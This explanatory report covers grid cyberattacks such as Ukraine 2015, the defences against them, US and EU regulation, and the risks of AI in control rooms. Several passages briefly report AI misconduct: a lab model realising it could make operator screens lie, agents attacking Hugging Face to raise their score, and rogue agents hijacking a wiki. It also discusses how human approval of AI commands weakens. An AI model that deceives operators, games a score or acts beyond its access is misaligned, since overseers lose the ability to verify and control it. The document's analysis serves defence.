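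The obvious precaution is to have a dispatcher approve each switching step the AI recommends. This works only if the dispatcher can judge the recommendation without relying on the AI. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the model that reached 14 devices recognized that it could send them commands and also "make the operator screens lie". A dispatcher who gets all their information through the AI would be approving its commands almost blindly. Someone who approves hundreds of correct recommendations may also stop checking them carefully.

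An AI system that could only switch breakers would probably cause a shorter outage than the intruders did in 2015. Dispatchers could disable its account and close the breakers again from the control room, because their computers and the converters would still work. If the company also let the AI manage its computers or update its equipment, dispatchers could no longer count on restoring power this way.

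Shared use is a greater concern. If many utilities bought the same AI system, a faulty update could cause the same mistake in all their networks on the same day. Their networks would in practice be a single control domain, like rooftop solar systems that depend on one manufacturer's cloud service.

### Has AI caused an outage yet?

Attackers have caused physical disruption in 2026, but nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI system. Help Net Security reported in October that attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. According to MeriTalk, Mischa Beckett of the technology company GDIT said that attacks on water systems in the Midwest that summer had been attributed to Iran.

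AI has played a part in attacks on ordinary computer systems. Engadget reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions lost some of its online services for days after an "AI-powered hack". The outage affected websites rather than the electricity supply, and it is unclear from that phrase how much of the work the AI did.

Other claims are speculation. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* cites a series of American outages in late 2026, including a halt to air traffic, and discusses what would happen if rogue software caused the next one. It does not show that AI caused any of the 2026 outages.

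An AI-assisted outage could go unrecognized, as the attack on the smaller Polish heat and power plant did for months. Even with good logs, it can be hard to tell commands an AI system chose from commands a person typed.

### How far does the comparison with Ukraine hold?

In an article about threats to American AI infrastructure, Small Wars Journal (2026) calls Sandworm's record since the 2015 outages an "operational proof of concept." The comparison is reasonable because the article is about what a hostile state might do to AI systems, but it does not show that an AI system would attack a power grid.

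If the attribution to Russian military intelligence is right, the people behind the Ukrainian attacks were officers of a state in conflict with Ukraine, and somebody chose their targets for them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score. People remain the more immediate danger to power grids, as Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) argues. It contrasts the alarm over OpenAI's agents with two low-tech acts of sabotage that people carried out in Germany around the same time.

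This objection is convincing about AI that acts on its own, but it does not apply to people who use AI. State backing gave the intruders in Ukraine's grid months of paid time, specialists and protection from arrest. AI could cheaply replace some of the time and specialists. The commercial models have safeguards against such use, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without them. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh therefore expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

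The need to understand physical equipment is a more lasting obstacle. In Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), researchers at the security firm Kaspersky describe many modern attacks on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy." The attackers who do real damage are those who understand the machinery. Such knowledge matters a great deal for destroying a transformer, though opening breakers takes almost none.

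CSET argued that machine learning would help skilled attackers of industrial systems but not less skilled ones. The Mexican case is evidence against the claim about less skilled attackers, since AI led an attacker with no apparent interest in industrial systems to a water utility's gateway. But an attacker who finds the gateway would also need to know what to do with the pumps behind it, so CSET may still be right about physical damage.

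The Ukrainian outages were also short. If an AI system repeated the 2015 attack exactly, crews could still close the breakers by hand within hours, no matter how many agents took part. Anyone who argues that the blackouts preview an AI catastrophe must therefore assume lasting damage to transformers and other high-voltage equipment, which neither attack caused.

The Kyiv intruders may have tried to make such damage possible, but their tool for disabling relays failed because it sent its messages to the wrong addresses. An AI model that checks whether its last step worked, as Booz Allen's did when it changed the wrong operator screen, might have noticed the error and fixed it. Disabling the relays would not have destroyed anything by itself, however.

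## Which defences would have limited the damage?

A second login check between the office and control networks would probably have done most to stop the 2015 attack, because the intruders reached the breakers with stolen passwords. But the intruders had months to look for another way in. E-ISAC therefore describes how an attacker might adapt to each defence, and ICS-CERT advises companies to plan for attackers already using the control system against them.

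### Closing the route to the dispatchers' screens

Two-factor login requires a password and something else, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. ICS-CERT warns against using two factors that a thief can easily steal together, such as a password and a certificate file on the same computer.

The location of the check also matters. The intruders already controlled computers inside the office networks, so a check only on staff connecting from home might not have stopped them. The utilities would have needed to require it again at the boundary of the control network.

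E-ISAC expects attackers who encounter two-factor login to look for connections that are already open, such as a trusted supplier's permanent VPN link. They could also take control of the computer of an employee who is connected to the company and the open internet at the same time, a setup called split tunnelling, and use the connection after the employee has passed both checks. E-ISAC recommends banning split tunnelling and sending all remote users through an intermediate computer that security staff can watch.

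ICS-CERT also recommends separate login systems for the office and control networks, so that a password stolen in one does not work in the other. With separate logins, the intruders would have gained much less from their months in the office networks. Separation would also protect the two-factor check, because an intruder who controls the office directory may be able to switch the check off if that directory enforces it. An attacker could still record what an engineer types when logging in to the control network from an office computer, as BlackEnergy was able to do.

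Some connections, such as those that supply planners with data, don't need to carry commands. A data diode is an optical link that carries data in only one direction, and no password or software setting can reverse it. ICS-CERT prefers diodes to "read only" accounts, which depend on software permissions. If diodes had been the only links out of the control networks, neither of the intruders' routes to the breakers would have worked. An attacker would have had to find somebody to carry malware in on a memory stick or a laptop. *Lessons Learned From a Forensic Analysis of the Ukrainian Power Grid Cyberattack* describes this as more complex and expensive. But engineers could not have used those links for remote repairs.

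Where remote control is necessary, ICS-CERT recommends that the operator open each session for a limited time, much as maintenance workers lock and tag a switch while they work. It says suppliers should not have a permanent connection. If a company opened remote access for two hours a week, an intruder could use it only about 1% of the time, and any connection outside those hours would be an obvious warning. An attacker could still wait for a session to open, or telephone the control room posing as a supplier's engineer and ask for one. E-ISAC expects attackers to try calling users and help desks if emails stop working.

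### Noticing the intruders

These barriers are much weaker if an attacker has months to test them and nobody is watching. Bock assessed Prykarpattiaoblenergo against IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial security. The part he used has 51 requirements in seven areas and grades protection by level. Levels 3 and 4 are normally recommended against state-backed attackers. The company had a firewall, strong passwords and extensive logging, but it scored zero in five of the seven areas because it lacked basics such as two-factor login and intrusion detection on the control network.

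Bock concludes that level 2 would have been enough to detect the intruders during their months of preparation. He adds that the intruders could probably have matched that level with more advanced methods, but did not need to.

The assessment is rough because four requirements did not apply and Bock could not judge another 25, which leaves 22. He also worked for Sentryo, which sold monitoring for industrial networks. He describes the firewall rules as strict, while Whitehead and colleagues call them badly configured, but they agree that the intruders got past the firewall with passwords alone.

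Monitoring works best with specific alarms. ICS-CERT suggests an alarm for local accounts that log in from remote internet addresses. E-ISAC notes that sending new firmware over a network causes an easily spotted jump in traffic. An alarm for this could have shown staff that the intruders were overwriting the converters, though the breakers were already open by then. E-ISAC also advises security staff to ask dispatchers about anything odd, because intruders who are learning a system may send a harmless test command. If the companies had copied their logs to a separate system, KillDisk could not have erased the evidence so easily.

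An attacker can try to avoid setting off an alarm by working slowly, at normal hours and from the usual computers. Staff who receive an alarm need the authority to cut the remote connection.

### Checking commands and firmware

E-ISAC suggests that control software could require the operator to confirm a command. A confirmation window on the same screen would have been useless in 2015, because the intruders controlled the mouse and could have clicked it. The confirmation would have to come from another person at another workstation. Requiring this for every breaker would slow work after a storm, but a company could require it only when somebody opens breakers at several substations within minutes, which is unusual outside an emergency.

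Like areas of responsibility, this check exists only in the control software, which the Kyiv intruders bypassed by sending commands straight to the equipment. Authenticated protocols would have blocked those commands if Industroyer had run on a computer without the necessary keys. If it had run on the control computer that held the keys, it might have been able to use them.

Authenticating commands would not have protected the breakers in 2015, because the intruders sent theirs through the companies' own DMS servers, which would have authenticated them like any other commands.

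Digitally signed firmware would have stopped the intruders from installing their faulty firmware on the converters. The manufacturer signs each version, and a device that checks signatures rejects any version the manufacturer did not sign. ICS-CERT points out that both the manufacturer and the owner have to support signing, and advises companies to consider it when they buy equipment.

Even with signed firmware, an attacker could disable a converter in other ways. E-ISAC expects some attackers to reach it through another device at the substation or by visiting in person. Signed firmware would not have helped the Polish wind farms, where the attackers changed the converters' settings, not their firmware. Turning off remote management when nobody needs it would have made both attacks harder. E-ISAC also recommends disconnecting building systems from the control network, which might have protected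 the backup power supplies in 2015.

### Would application whitelisting have helped?

With application whitelisting, security software checks each program before it runs and blocks any that isn't on an approved list, as NCCIC's *Guidelines for Application Whitelisting in Industrial Control Systems* explains. The software doesn't need to recognize malware, so it can stop a program that nobody has seen before.

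The intruders opened most of the breakers with the companies' own remote support tools and distribution management system (DMS) software. A whitelist would have allowed these programs, because it controls which programs run, not who uses them or which breakers they open. It also would not have stopped the remote DMS client, which ran on an outside computer where the company's whitelist did not apply.

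ICS-CERT nevertheless made whitelisting one of its main recommendations. It argued that a whitelist would have blocked BlackEnergy if the intruders got in through the emails, and that even if they got in another way, it would have limited the damage by blocking KillDisk. Servers and dispatchers' workstations suit whitelisting well because they run the same few programs for years.

Robert Lee, who co-wrote the E-ISAC study, objected that "the focus on application whitelisting and patching infrastructure is misplaced," in a passage quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages*. He called both measures good starting places but said that nothing in ICS-CERT's public alert would have stopped the attack, because the attackers had spent months studying the companies. The E-ISAC study makes the same point about whitelisting. It might have blocked some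 of the first infections, but these were on office computers, where a whitelist is harder to maintain.

Lee was right that whitelisting would not have stopped the attackers from opening the breakers, and ICS-CERT was probably right that it would have blocked KillDisk. Saving the control-room computers would have shortened the months of limited operation, but it would have done less to shorten the outage itself, since crews restored power by hand. An intruder with administrator rights over the whitelist could also add KillDisk to the approved programs.

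Among other measures, the ICS-CERT alert recommended isolating control networks, limiting remote access and using strong multi-factor login, which all concern the route the intruders took. Lee therefore overstated his case when he claimed that nothing on ICS-CERT's list would have stopped the attack. A month later, his own study supported many of its recommendations and proposed two-factor login for the VPN.

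### Planning for a hostile control system

ICS-CERT's most important advice to companies was to write and practise plans for operating or shutting down safely after a break-in, however the attacker got in. These plans should assume that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

Assuming that the control system is hostile goes further than the usual assumption that it has failed, leaving its screens dark and its commands without effect. A hostile system may show an open breaker as closed, reopen one that a crew has just closed, or close one while somebody is working on the line. Dispatchers therefore have to confirm important information by another route, and crews have to switch a breaker to local control before they rely on its position.

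E-ISAC's recommendations, together with those of Whitehead and colleagues, show what a plan for a hostile control system would contain.

Staff need a way to stop control signals from computers they no longer trust. Utilities need to decide in advance who may do this and what signs are enough to justify it. Bock argues that the dispatchers could have ended the attack by unplugging the cable between the office and control networks, but that nobody had trained them to take such a disruptive step on their own. His view that the attack was also too fast for them to react is less convincing, because he says it lasted about ten minutes, while the timeline in Whitehead and colleagues' study covers an hour.

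Pausing remote switching by mistake would usually do little harm, because customers keep their power while staff investigate. The company can't operate equipment remotely in the meantime, which matters most during a storm or when the network is already under strain.

**Isolating parts of the network.** E-ISAC borrows the term "load shed" from grid operators, who cut off some customers to save the rest of the system. On a computer network, staff would disconnect the segments and machines they do not need to run the grid. Whitehead and colleagues recommend that engineers build in the separation points beforehand and set up protective relays to keep working when cut off from the network. If the company cannot recover everything quickly, E-ISAC suggests dividing the system into islands that staff can restore and run one at a time.

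The plan also has to cover communication, because the 2015 intruders attacked the companies' telephones. E-ISAC recommends a second communications system for essential work and an arrangement with telephone companies to filter floods of calls.

**Rebuilding from known good copies.** Investigators need to find out how the attackers got in and whether they are still there before staff reconnect anything. Staff can then reinstall all software from scratch and restore settings from offline backups. E-ISAC advises companies to keep copies of software installers, firmware, control settings and protection logic, with digital fingerprints that reveal any changes.

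E-ISAC suggests taking complete backup images of some control-room systems every 6 to 12 months. The intruders in Ukraine started installing extra backdoors in April 2015, so an image made that summer could have contained one. A company that kept only its latest image might have restored the intruders' access along with its own software. To avoid this, it would have needed an older image or the original installers.

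Backups do not replace a ruined converter, so companies also need spare devices. E-ISAC suggests that companies that run short borrow from other utilities or suppliers. Borrowing becomes harder if an attacker ruins the same model at several companies at once, as the 2015 intruders may have done. Attackers may also target backups they can reach over the network, so companies have to keep some copies offline.

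This kind of planning suits power companies because grid operators already routinely calculate what would happen if they lost a particular line or power station. E-ISAC proposes doing the same for computers and network links, then practising with both the security staff and the people who run the grid.

### Do the defences depend on who the attacker is?

Many defences keep out people who should not have access, so they do little against an employee or software agent that the company has given access. Limits on what anyone can do in a single session apply to intruders, employees and software agents alike.

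| Defence | Outsider with a stolen password | Employee or software agent with a valid account |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Blocks the login | No effect |
| Separate office and control logins | Blocks passwords stolen in the office | No effect |
| Searches for known malware | Help only if the attacker uses it | Help only if the account holder uses it |
| Application whitelisting | Blocks new programs, not approved ones | Blocks new programs, not approved ones |
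| Monitoring of accounts and traffic | May reveal unusual logins | May reveal unusual behaviour |
| One-way links | Block commands from outside | Block commands from outside, not from the control room |
| Time-limited remote access | Shortens the opportunity | Shortens it for remote users only |
| Confirmation by a second person | Limits the number of breakers | Limits the number of breakers |
| Areas of responsibility | Limit the reach of each session | Limit the reach of each session |
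| Signed firmware | Protects the converters | Protects the converters |
| Plan for a hostile control system | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage |

Searching for known malware is the defence that depends most on the attacker's choice of tools. Investigators published patterns for finding BlackEnergy, but E-ISAC expected the group to switch to a new version or a different program. An employee or an AI agent with permission to operate breakers may not need malware to cause a blackout.

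Requiring a second person to confirm a command protects against an attacker only if that person is independent of whoever issued it. An intruder who controls two accounts can use one to confirm commands from the other, and two copies of the same AI model may make the same mistake.

### American rules and their limits

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards apply to the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and the transmission network. By law, that system excludes local distribution.

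The three Ukrainian companies were distributors, and similar American facilities would have been exempt from the American standards except "in very limited and specific situations", Ted Gutierrez, who helped write a SANS course on the standards, noted after the attack. If the rules had applied, he wrote, remote users would have had to connect through an intermediate computer with multi-factor login. He also found that compliance checks mostly ignored backup power supplies. The transmission substation that the Kyiv intruders blacked out is closer to what the American rules cover.

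The standards have mainly guarded the edge of the control network and left activity inside it unmonitored. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved a rule that will require companies to record normal traffic inside their control networks, detect and assess anything unusual, and protect the records from tampering. The rule is meant to reveal activity like that of the 2015 intruders, who used valid logins to move around inside the networks.

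FERC estimates that about 400 of the 1,636 American organizations subject to the security standards will have extra paperwork. It puts the cost at $11.6 million a year for the first three years, or about $29,000 a year per organization. (Its table gives $32,116, which does not match the items listed above it.) The estimate covers only paperwork, so sensors, software and analysts will cost extra. Trade associations warned that extending the monitoring to more systems could be expensive and produce too many false alarms. FERC replied that they had offered no evidence about the cost and that companies could adjust their alarms.

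A second version, CIP-015-2, adds systems that control access to the network or to buildings. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, these include firewalls, authentication gateways and the servers that control door locks. FERC has a good reason for the extension, since two of the three incidents in NERC's 2024 report were attempts to compromise systems that control or monitor access to the network.

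FERC approved the second version in August 2026, but its requirements will not apply for years. The security consultancy behind Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | Monitoring required |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Traffic inside the most important control-centre networks |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems at those control centres |
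| 1 October 2030 | Traffic at other medium-impact sites with outside network connections |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems for those sites |

The first deadline comes nearly 13 years after the Ukrainian companies lost control of their breakers. Companies can start earlier, and some probably have.

The standards rate each system's potential impact on the grid as high, medium or low. Low-impact systems have had the lightest duties, but since 1 April 2026 their owners have had to manage suppliers' remote access, which includes identifying when a connection is active. pv magazine's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) reports that most organizations already had some controls, but many could not trace every connection, and some could not say with confidence whether a supplier was connected at a given moment. FERC has also approved a rule on intrusion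 detection and password protection for remote users of low-impact systems, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

FERC's audits suggest that compliance is generally good. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) says most of the procedures auditors examined met the requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describes a similar result a year later. But the audits cover only some of the regulated companies, and they don't cover distributors outside the rules.

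The 2026 audits also found that some affiliates and outside firms were running several companies' power plants from one control point. Together the plants were large enough for a medium rating, but each company had rated its own as low-impact. The companies therefore followed rules meant for small plants, even though anyone who broke into the control point could have operated all of them.

Auditors found AI tools more and more often in the protected networks as well. Companies generally controlled the tools' access, though in different ways. This does not mean the tools could operate breakers.

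### European rules

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers electricity distribution companies as well as transmission operators, and requires them to manage risks with measures such as backups, access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor login. A separate EU code for electricity cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, applies to companies whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries.

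A directive takes effect through national law, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had still not fully complied.
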